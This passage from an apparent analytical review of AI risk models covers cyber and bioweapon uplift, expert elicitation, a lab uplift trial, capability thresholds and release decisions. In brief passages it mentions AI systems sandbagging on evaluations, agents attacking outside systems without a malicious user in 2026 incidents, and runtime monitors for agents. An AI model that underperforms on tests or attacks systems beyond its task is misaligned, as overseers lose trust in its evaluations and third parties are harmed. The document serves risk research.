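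The error from assuming independence grows with the length of the chain. With six such steps, the assumption gives 1.6 percent, while the correct average is 13.1 percent. For alternative routes, assuming independence makes the estimate too high, as in the earlier example of the stolen password.

Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware escape detection.

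Asking experts careful questions can remove the error in some cases. If half of all firms are weak and half are strong, an expert who considers only the firms that failed to stop the earlier steps would answer 50, 68 and 76 percent, which multiply to about 26 percent. But if all firms are alike and the expert doesn't know whether the success rate is 20 or 80 percent, the expert would give the same wide range for every step, and a simulation that draws the three values separately would average 12.5 percent. SaferAI reduces this problem by tying the steps to benchmark scores and using one expert at a time, but its simulation still draws each step separately from that expert's ranges.

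A copula would let the analyst link those draws. It is a function that joins separate distributions into a dependent whole:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁(x) is the probability that the first factor is at most x, F₂(y) is the probability that the second is at most y, and F(x, y) is the probability of both. In a simulation, the copula C sets the percentile of each draw, and each factor's own distribution converts that percentile into a value. If C links two steps strongly, a high draw for one usually comes with a high draw for the other. In the three-step example, a copula that moves the steps together half the time and independently otherwise gives 19.25 percent, even though each step still averages 50 percent.

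In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they left copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity. If they can identify a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, they can add it to the network as a node with arrows to each step it affects. They see copulas as a tool for cases where nobody can identify the cause.

Leaving out the dependence is itself an assumption, and in a chain of necessary steps it usually makes the estimate too low. There are still good reasons to leave it out. Touzet and colleagues warn that selecting the right copula can be difficult, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the added quantities may be too uncertain to be worth including.

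Faulty tests can create dependence between whole scenarios. Testers may fail to draw out an AI system's full abilities, or the system may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Either problem would make every estimate based on those tests too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, if included in risk models, would have more influence than any other factor.

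### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose eight experts estimate yearly harm at $10 million and a ninth estimates it at $1 billion. The median is $10 million and the mean is $120 million. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about $17 million. A developer that withholds any system with expected harm above $100 million would withhold this one if it used the mean, but release it if it used the median or the geometric mean.

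The mean is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct. A one in nine chance of $1 billion contributes $111 million to expected harm, which the median leaves out. The median is better if the expert who estimated $1 billion misread the question or typed two extra zeros. An analyst can't tell which case applies from the numbers alone and has to read the expert's reasons.

The results also depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose each gang succeeds once a year, and three experts estimate the number of gangs and the damage per success.

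| Expert | Gangs | Damage per success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Second | 100 | $400,000 | $40 million |
| Third | 400 | $100,000 | $40 million |
| Median | 100 | $100,000 | $40 million |

The median of the three experts' totals is $40 million, but multiplying their median number of gangs by their median damage per gang gives $10 million. Two of the experts expect $40 million in harm, for different reasons.

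### Rare catastrophes

SaferAI's ranges express uncertainty about average yearly harm, so even a narrow range reveals little about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one kind of attack causes $27 million of damage every year. Another causes $17 million in most years, with a one in 1,000 chance each year of a further $10 billion. Both average $27 million a year, and a well-informed panel could give both the same narrow range.

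The two kinds of attack differ in how likely they are to cause losses above a given amount. The chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year is zero for the first kind and 0.1 percent for the second, or about 2 percent over 20 years. Murray and colleagues accept that decision makers may prefer such a probability to an expected value. They also think their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme losses account for much of the total, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

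A risk curve plots this probability for every size of loss. Touzet and colleagues describe Paté-Cornell's 1996 scale, which ranks a single risk curve as the second-highest level of analysis and a family of curves as the highest. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 100, a single averaged curve shows about 0.5 percent, while a family of curves shows both estimates and therefore how far the experts disagree.

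These probabilities are more useful than an average for planning against disaster, but they can be even harder to estimate. Suppose every successful attack costs at least $1 million, and the chance of a larger loss follows the formula

P(loss > x) = ($1 million ÷ x)^α

Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the median loss from $1.6 million to $1.9 million, and an analyst with a couple of dozen records could easily confuse the two cases. But the chance that an attack costs more than $1 billion rises 16-fold, from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,000. The mean loss rises less steeply, from $3 million to $11 million.

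### Scenarios and structure

A precise sum over nine scenarios is not an estimate of total cyber risk. Suppose the nine add up to $5 billion a year, give or take 10 percent, but cover between a tenth and a half of all harm from cyber attacks. The total could be from about $10 billion to $50 billion, and better estimates for the nine scenarios would hardly narrow that range.

SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations. To choose nine scenarios, the researchers favoured common and realistic combinations, removed near duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but because of that last criterion, the result is not an estimate of how often AI helps in cyber attacks generally.

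Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they also favoured attacks with a long history, and new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI-enabled worm, are missing. They consider this acceptable because their forecast covers only the next 12 months, when they expect novel attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk. They also found that they often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it accurately, which reduced coverage.

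Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many current results as lower bounds. Lower bounds can help compare safeguards, but a regulator needs an upper bound to show that risk is below a threshold. The results are valid lower bounds only if the included scenarios are not overestimated or counted twice. For example, SaferAI's scenario about thieves who sell stolen passwords includes the damage ransomware gangs do with those passwords. If an analyst added a separate scenario for gangs that buy passwords, the sum would count some of that damage twice.

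A risk model's structure can affect its results as much as its coverage does. In the earlier example of 10,000 hackers, treating them as a single class gave a 25 percent chance of a worm attack, while treating them as individuals gave 92 percent. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different structures and comparing them. If the results differ, researchers can look for the assumption responsible. If the results agree, researchers should be more confident in them, though not by much if the risk models all use the same experts or data.

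### Are relative results safer?

Murray and colleagues warn about the exact figures but think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two risk models could give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. They present this as a possibility, not a finding from actual risk models.

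The ransom gangs provide a simple test. Each row below changes one assumption in the original calculation.

| Assumption | Baseline harm | Harm with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | $10 million | $27 million | 2.7 |
| Damage per success is three times as high throughout | $30 million | $81 million | 2.7 |
| The baseline success rate is 1 percent, not 2 percent | $5 million | $27 million | 5.4 |
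| AI raises the number of gangs to 500, not 150 | $10 million | $90 million | 9.0 |
| One expert in nine expects $1 billion with AI, and the analyst takes the mean | $10 million | $135 million | 13.5 |

Uplift, the ratio of estimated risk with AI to the baseline, stays the same only when an error multiplies both estimates equally. This helps with damage per attack, which nobody knows very well. But dividing by the baseline can't remove errors in the estimated effect of AI, which has the least data behind it. SaferAI's human and simulated experts started from the same baseline, yet their uplift estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold.

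Ignoring dependence between steps distorts the uplift ratio less than the baseline probability of success. In the three-step example, suppose AI raises the two possible success rates from 20 and 80 percent to 30 and 90 percent. Assuming independence gives an uplift of 1.7, while the correct figure is about 1.5. The same assumption makes the baseline probability too low by a factor of 2.

To rank scenarios by added harm, an analyst needs baselines that are at least correct relative to each other. If AI triples a $10 million risk and raises a $1 billion risk by 10 percent, the first risk grows more in proportion, but the second adds five times as much harm ($100 million compared with $20 million).

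The direction of an estimated change in risk is more reliable than its size, but not always reliable. Human and simulated experts agreed that AI raises the risk of ransomware against small firms, but disagreed about how much. The estimated decreases in risk in two other scenarios are less reliable because they came partly from narrower ranges around the simulated experts' best guesses. An analyst can check the direction by seeing whether it is the same for the best guess, the median and the mean.

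As in the loss-of-control example, a ranking of safeguards within one scenario can be correct even if the estimated total is far off. But the order could reverse if the estimates of the safeguards' effects are wrong, or if gangs can get around the top-ranked safeguard by entering another way.

Conclusions about which factor matters most are less reliable, because changing one input, such as the number of gangs from 150 to 500, can make a single factor dominate. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the factors keep the same ranking when different people supply the inputs.

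## Checking the models against trials and events

Changing the assumptions in a risk model shows how much they affect its estimate, but not which of them are right. Trials can test a single step in the causal chain from capability to harm, and later losses can in principle test the estimate of total harm. Incidents can also reveal a route to harm that the analysts left out.

### A laboratory trial

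*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the latest AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

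The organisers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out a procedure and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

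The results for the individual tasks are more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they took about six days less. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a moderate hindrance as well as a large benefit.

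### From one step to a whole chain

If AI helps with only one step of an attack, an uplift of 1.4 raises expected harm by 40 percent. If it helps equally with three steps, expected harm becomes 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as large, and the uncertainty grows even faster.

| Assumption | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with one step | 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| AI helps with three steps, and the uplift is the same at each | 2.7 | 0.4 to 18 |
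| AI helps with three steps, and the errors are independent | 2.7 | about 0.9 to 8 |
| Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks together | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |

The second row assumes that if the true uplift is 2.62 at one step, it is 2.62 at all of them. In the third row, an overestimate at one step can offset an underestimate at another, so the interval is narrower.

Hong and colleagues' own estimate for the full sequence is much lower than 2.7. One likely reason is that AI helped less with some tasks than with others. Another is that the people whom AI helps at an easy step may fail at a hard one. Suppose 60 of 100 novices can grow cells, and 10 of those 60 can also assemble DNA. If AI raises the number who can grow cells to 84, but the extra 24 can't assemble DNA, the number who can do both is still 10. The uplift at the first step is 1.4, but the share of those people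 who can also assemble DNA falls from 17 to 12 percent. An analyst who assumed an uplift of 1.0 at the second step would calculate a total uplift of 1.4, when the true total is 1.0.

The trial, on which Righetti was a senior author, also bears on his main bioterrorism scenario, in which AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. A standard calculation from the core-task counts gives a range for AI's effect from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. An increase of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for these participants and AI systems. But the trial does not test his scenario exactly, because most participants were still undergraduates and they had to produce a different virus.

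### Why the result may not carry over

Novices are only one group of possible attackers. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, so trained biologists might gain more from the same AI system. But they also have less to learn, which would reduce the gain. The trial doesn't show which effect is larger, because nobody in it had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

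The AI systems in the trial are now more than a year old, and participants received GPT-5 only two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both AI systems and people's skill at using them will improve.

The laboratory conditions also differed from those of an attack. The organisers supplied equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. In Righetti's chain, the trial is evidence only for the share of people who could make a virus.

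Part of the difficulty was bad advice. Joe Torres, another senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the AI systems would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, RAND and the non-profit SecureBio later analysed the participants' conversations with AI and found that incorrect advice was frequent, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. If so, more accurate AI systems could produce a larger uplift, even if they can't teach hands-on skills.

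### Higher scores on a computer

A risk model that uses test scores as its indicator depends on how well those scores predict practical success. Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Access to o3 and similar systems did not produce a comparable advantage in the laboratory.

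*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how well novices did biology tasks on a computer with AI's help. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 people with technical training did longer programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

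AI systems working alone often did better than novices using them. Hindustan Times reported that on a test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest AI systems alone 55 to 61 percent. The novices were not getting the most out of the AI. An analyst who used the AI system's own score to estimate what an attacker could do with it would have overestimated novices' performance even before they entered a laboratory.

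The two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 doesn't measure how much uplift disappears in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' sample was also small, and its participants knew whether they had AI. Still, multiplying the computer-based uplift of 4.16 across three laboratory steps would give a total uplift of 72, compared with 2.7 for the laboratory figure of 1.4.

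The phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues provides a comparable measure for one step of a cyber attack. People clicked on AI-written messages 4.5 times as often as on ordinary ones. Messages written by human experts did about as well as the AI-written ones, so the uplift at this step is about 1.0 for a gang that already employs a skilled writer. An estimate of uplift therefore needs to specify what the attacker could do without AI.

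Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test whether an AI agent can carry out an intrusion on a simulated computer network, called an attack range. Such a test could cover several steps together. Suppose an agent completes each of three steps in half of the separate tests but completes the whole intrusion in 25 percent of attempts. Multiplying the separate results would give only 12.5 percent, so the test would show that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The test would not measure how many gangs would use the agent, and the agent could do better on a network without active defenders than it would against a real firm.

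### How well experts predicted the trial

SaferAI's estimates depend on experts' ability to predict how much AI will help, and the laboratory trial was a rare chance to check such predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

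| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, especially in the group with AI. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the observed percentages. But the ratio of their two medians, 1.3, is closer to the trial's result than the superforecasters' ratio, and it nearly matches Hong and colleagues' modelled estimate for the sequence. A panel can therefore misjudge the baseline badly and still give a reasonable estimate of uplift. However, with only 17 virologists and a noisy trial, the match could easily be luck.

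This is a reason for caution about risk models that use expert panels, although the forecasters were judging biology, not cyber attacks. SaferAI's practice of supplying a researched baseline would have prevented part of the error. The larger error was about the effect of AI, which is what SaferAI asks its experts to estimate.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or caused at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

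The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate of the outbreak's probability rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A causal chain that multiplied the whole risk by five would give 1.5 percent. The smaller increase makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who can already do the work. The forecasters also expected a 7 percent success rate with AI in an actual repeat in 2026, which researchers can check.

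### Whether AI has reached SaferAI's highest level

Murray and colleagues considered the best AI of October 2025 and a higher, "saturated" level, at which AI can reliably do all the tasks in Cybench and BountyBench. They represented the saturated level by the tasks Randsubware on Cybench and Pytorch on BountyBench.

AI was approaching that level quickly on Cybench and more slowly on BountyBench. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent later that year. On BountyBench, the best result rose from 5 percent in February 2025 to 12.5 percent, so AI was still far from meeting the saturated condition when SaferAI ran its simulations.

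Those figures are now outdated. Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, so the best AI systems have plausibly come much closer to SaferAI's highest level. But exploiting flaws in one browser is different from the tasks in BountyBench, and Halstead and Righetti did not investigate Mythos's exploit abilities in depth.

SaferAI defines the capability level by what an AI system can do in a single attempt, so a high score based on repeated attempts could overstate it. A system that solves a task in only 30 percent of attempts will solve it at least once in ten tries 97 percent of the time. A tester who allows ten tries would therefore publish a near-perfect score, even though a gang that had only one chance would usually fail. The estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access, so they would not apply in full to a system that only approved users can reach.

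Once AI can reliably solve every benchmark task, SaferAI's risk model would give the same estimate for a system that can only just solve the hardest task and for a much more capable successor. The researchers would need harder tests and new expert estimates to go with them.

### Comparing the prediction with recorded losses

Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 percent in 2025, and reported losses from AI-related scams equaled about a fifth of that increase. If none of those scams would have happened without AI, and AI had no other effect, the uplift in recorded losses would be a factor of 1.04. If AI caused the whole increase, the uplift would be 1.26. The true uplift could fall outside this range, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and losses could have risen or fallen without AI.

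SaferAI expected harm to rise in seven of its nine scenarios. An increase in reported losses is consistent with that prediction, but it would also be consistent with AI having made no difference. The scenario in which criminals use phishing to redirect a firm's invoice payments is probably the best one to check more closely. SaferAI estimated the largest uplift for that scenario, and its losses are transfers of money to criminals, which the FBI records better than espionage or sabotage.

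Even perfect records would not directly test the prediction, because Murray and colleagues compare a world without useful AI with one in which every attacker in the scenario fully uses it. They write that readers should not treat the results as a forecast of real risk in the coming years. The next table uses the ransom gangs to illustrate the problem. It starts, as before, with only a quarter of victims reporting the crime, so the records show a baseline of $2.5 million. Each row adds one change to those above it.

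| Change | Actual harm | Recorded harm | Recorded harm compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gang uses AI, and the prediction is correct | $27 million | $6.75 million | 2.7 |
| Only 40 percent of AI's effect has arrived so far | $16.8 million | $4.2 million | 1.7 |
| Better defences prevent a third of the harm | $11.2 million | $2.8 million | 1.1 |
| The share of victims who report rises to 35 percent | $11.2 million | $3.9 million | 1.6 |

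In the third row, AI makes harm 1.7 times as large as the $6.7 million it would have been with improved defences and no AI. An investigator might nonetheless conclude that AI has had almost no effect. In the last row, recorded harm rises by 40 percent although actual harm has not changed.

The second row has two explanations. Recorded harm would also be 1.7 times the baseline if every gang used AI and the prediction of 2.7 was too high. Investigators can tell these explanations apart only if they know how many gangs use AI and what they use it for.

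Publication delays slow the check. The FBI published its 2025 figures in 2026, so a comparable total for 2026 is not due until 2027. By then, attackers may be using AI systems very different from those the experts considered. Murray and colleagues expect to keep revising their risk models, and to retire some, as gangs and defenders change their methods. For a fair check, SaferAI would have to keep a dated copy of each estimate, because otherwise it could adjust a risk model to fit the losses the model was supposed to predict.

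### Scoring the forecast of a $10 billion worm

The median expert in the worm survey put the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 at 12 percent if AI stopped improving and 41 percent if AI could help many hackers write elite exploits.

Neither condition describes 2026. AI continued to improve, and Halstead and Righetti do not think it has met their condition. However, they find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level system would meet it if anyone could download it without safeguards.

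One rough solution is to combine the two estimates:

P(attack) = c × 0.41 + (1 − c) × 0.12

Here c is the probability that hackers had the specified help in 2026. If c is 20 percent, the combined forecast is about 18 percent. A researcher could score it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and this forecast would score 0.03 without an attack and 0.68 with one. But the researcher would have to choose c before knowing the outcome, and the formula treats partial progress as no progress.

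One year will provide little evidence about which estimate was better. A year without such an attack is only 1.5 times as likely under the 12 percent estimate as under the 41 percent estimate. Distinguishing the experts' baseline of 12 percent from the superforecasters' 5 percent is even harder. The odds favoring the superforecasters' figure over the experts' would increase tenfold only after about 30 consecutive years without an attack, under unchanged conditions.

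Scorers could even disagree about whether the outcome occurred. Estimates of NotPetya's damage range from $2.6 billion to about $10 billion, so whether an identical attack in 2026 counts could depend on the estimate. Scorers should decide in advance which losses to include and whose estimate to use.

The survey's condition is easier to test than its forecast of damage. Researchers could recruit moderately skilled hackers, give them AI for three months and count how many write an elite exploit. If ten of 40 succeeded, matching the survey's 25 percent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 14 to 40 percent. Such a trial would test the step that Halstead and Righetti consider the main obstacle, but it would not confirm the estimated damage.

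### Incidents without a human attacker

In several incidents in 2026, developers' own AI agents acted without a malicious user. One was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SaferAI's formula cannot account for these incidents because it starts with the number of human attackers, and if that number is zero, expected harm is zero.

The accident at Three Mile Island involved small leaks and human error, which the *Reactor Safety Study* had already identified as important. These AI incidents test the risk model differently because they followed a route that the model omits. Correcting the number of gangs or their success rate would not add that route. Jackson and colleagues note the same gap in established cybersecurity methods, which analysts designed for human threats and which do not account for AI systems as autonomous attackers.

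An analyst could add a separate chain for agents:

expected annual harm = number of agent sessions × probability that an agent attacks an outside system × probability that the attack causes damage × harm per damaging attack

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers run 10 million sessions a year, one in a million leads to an attack, 20 percent of attacks cause damage, and the damage from those averages $500,000. That makes ten attacks a year, two of them damaging, and $1 million of harm. This chain needs different evidence from the one for ransom gangs, such as how often agents leave their assigned task and how well the developer isolates them from the internet.

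The safeguards also differ, because refusing requests from criminals and banning their accounts would not stop an agent that the developer is running. Withholding an AI system from the public would reduce misuse but might leave the risk from internal agents unchanged. A developer that relied on SaferAI's chain alone could therefore overestimate the benefit of withholding a system.

Srivastava's R-BED framework already has a formula for harm that begins with a technical failure, and it could accommodate such incidents. Estimating the probabilities is harder. If three incidents of one kind occur in a year, the true average could be from about 0.6 to 9 a year. To turn that into a rate per session, outsiders would also need to know how many sessions developers ran.

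### Updating the estimates

Analysts could revise their estimate of the rate of agent incidents with the Bayesian updating that Jackson and colleagues propose. Suppose they expect one incident every two years and give that estimate the weight of two years of observations. If three incidents then occur in a single year, the revised estimate is four incidents in three years, or about 1.3 a year.

This works only for routes that the risk model includes. Under Bayes' rule, a route with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens, so updating on agent incidents, however many, could not correct SaferAI's chain. If the model gave even a small probability to unlisted routes, a breach that no listed route could explain would raise that probability sharply and prompt the analysts to look for a missing chain.

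Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose updating the estimates continuously while an AI system is in use. Monitoring software repeatedly predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the system's actual behaviour departs from that prediction, infers a likely cause, and adjusts the software's own parameters. If the estimated risk is too high, the software also changes how the AI system uses its data, hardware or algorithms.

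Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm and divide it approximately among three components:

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

Suppose an AI agent suddenly contacts far more outside computers than usual. A monitor might start with an 80 percent probability that nothing is wrong and a 20 percent probability that the AI model has become riskier. If this behaviour is ten times as likely when the model has become riskier as when nothing is wrong, the probability that the model has become riskier rises to 71 percent. The developer could then restrict the agent before anyone has confirmed damage.

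The monitor infers hidden levels of risk from behaviour rather than observing harm directly, and unusual behaviour may be harmless. An agent that has always behaved dangerously might hardly register as unusual, unless the developer has supplied other evidence of the danger. Banerjee and Raju prove that their method can keep risk within a set limit, but only under stated assumptions.

They also describe the three components as a deliberately limited first approximation. Human oversight, outside tools and interactions among several AI systems are not separate components, though developers could add them. These may matter most in incidents like the one at Hugging Face. CENTRY also monitors one AI system at a time, so a developer could use it to update the chance that its agents misbehave, but would need other data to estimate how many ransom gangs are active or how much their victims lose.

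## Whether the models improve decisions

An inaccurate estimate of harm can still lead to the right decision. In the running example, AI adds $17 million a year to the damage from ransom gangs. Suppose the developer could prevent 40 percent of this, or $6.8 million, with a monitoring system that costs $3 million a year. Monitoring would pay for itself as long as AI adds more than $7.5 million, so the estimate could be more than double the true figure without changing the decision. A smaller error could change the decision to release the AI system. If the developer weighs the $17 million against $20 million in benefits from release, and the harm is actually 20 percent higher than estimated, release does more harm than good.

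Developers decide whether to release a system and which safeguards to add. Developers and outside evaluators decide what to test, and governments decide how much risk the law allows. A rough risk model may be enough to choose a test, because the evaluator only needs to know where AI could change an attack most. A legal limit on expected harm, however, needs an estimate that a company with a lot to lose can't easily dispute.

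### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that a company first decide how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far its AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The company would then use risk models to work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit. It would base day-to-day decisions mainly on these capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

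Suppose a developer decides that its system may add at most $10 million a year to the harm from ransom gangs, and a risk model gives these invented estimates:

| Hardest hacking test the system passes | Estimated added harm | Added harm if the estimates are three times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | $4 million | $12 million |
| Medium | $9 million | $27 million |
| Hard | $17 million | $51 million |

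The first set of estimates implies that the developer should set its capability threshold at the hard test. If a system passes that test, safeguards must keep the gangs' access below about 59 percent, since 0.59 × $17 million is about $10 million. If the true figures are three times the estimates, even a system that passes only the easy test exceeds the limit, and one that passes the hard test needs safeguards that keep access below about 20 percent.

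Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates highly unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They would also let companies consider risk estimates directly in release decisions, as one factor among several. If the estimates improve, companies could give them more weight.

Some industries set two limits on risk. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under the usual version of this approach, operators whose risk falls between the two limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A middle band would suit AI because an uncertain estimate could require a developer to run more tests or notify a regulator without forcing it to cancel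 a release.

### Turning cyber thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to compare developers' cyber thresholds by translating them into dollars. They divide the global baseline of $500 billion a year among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to the sabotage of critical infrastructure. For each type, they assume that AI leads to extra attempts and calculate

added harm = extra attempts × probability that an extra attempt succeeds × harm per success

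The estimate for ransomware against large firms starts with 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that AI adds 10 percent, or 5,000. It also assumes that 60 percent of the added attempts succeed and that each success costs $4 million, which gives $12 billion a year in added harm. The 60 percent comes from tests in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six out of ten attempts. For all ten types of attack together, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the system through the developer's servers.

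They then adjust this total for how easily attackers could get access under other release conditions.

| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

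Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, an amount taken from California law. To keep the figures below that amount, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. They present this as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing safeguard achieves it.

They chose all the inputs themselves and say that the calculation does not determine release decisions. Even if the baseline is only $100 billion, public release adds $13.6 billion in harm, which is still above $1 billion. The result for vetted customers is less robust. The added harm would pass $1 billion if vetting let through just over three times as much misuse as they assume, and they have no measurements of how well vetting works.

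The test result has little influence on the total. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a system that never completes the simulated attack, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes whose inputs don't depend on that test. Taken literally, the $1 billion limit would rule out releasing even that system to the public, so the calculation can't identify the point at which a system becomes too dangerous to release.

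The formula also counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers used AI to reach the same success rates in the six most common types of attack, the same inputs would add $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion. But Anterola and colleagues also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They calculate that if that help prevented three quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

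The comparison with California law is also loose, as they acknowledge, because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas their figures add up a year of mostly small crimes.

They base their proposed threshold on the simulated attack, which avoids most of these problems. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a system's rate of complete successes is distinguishable from zero, with the number of trials and the computing budget fixed in advance. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the method they chose, a single success is enough to trigger the threshold, since even one in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25 percent. Requiring a lower end of at least 1 percent would avoid this, and two successes in ten would still be enough.

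### Why biology has no agreed number

Anterola and colleagues also tried to derive a threshold for biological weapons, but concluded that they had too little evidence. Their causal chain has six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection. Nobody has observed enough sophisticated attacks to estimate how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people would die.

Capability tests don't fill the gap, because most cover planning and pathogen design, and no widely accepted test covers stabilising or spreading the pathogen. AI could help a great deal with planning but hardly change the overall chance of success if attackers still fail at the physical stages. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain, has been confirmed by independent groups, and is hard enough to distinguish between new systems.

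They therefore describe a possible future threshold. It would apply when the 90th percentile of the uplift, calculated by combining experts' estimates in a simulation, exceeds a set ratio, such as two. The uplift would have to come mainly from obtaining, stabilising and spreading the pathogen. Suitable estimates don't yet exist for these stages.

Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism has such a wide range that a regulator could hardly use it to enforce a limit, but a developer can still use it to see which assumptions matter.

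For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a system would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months. They did not try to estimate harm, because there is no precedent from which to build a causal chain.

### What developers' thresholds say

Anterola and colleagues quote developers' cyber thresholds from frameworks published up to February 2026, and none of them contains a dollar amount or probability. Google DeepMind's comes closest to a risk threshold. It applies when an AI system gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold describes abilities, such as automating an entire attack against a reasonably well-defended target. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy left the cyber threshold undecided, and in February 2026 Anthropic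 dropped cyber attacks as a category.

This difference had visible effects in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated corporate attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it still restricted access to Mythos. A company can therefore make a cautious decision without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no published rule to check the decision against.

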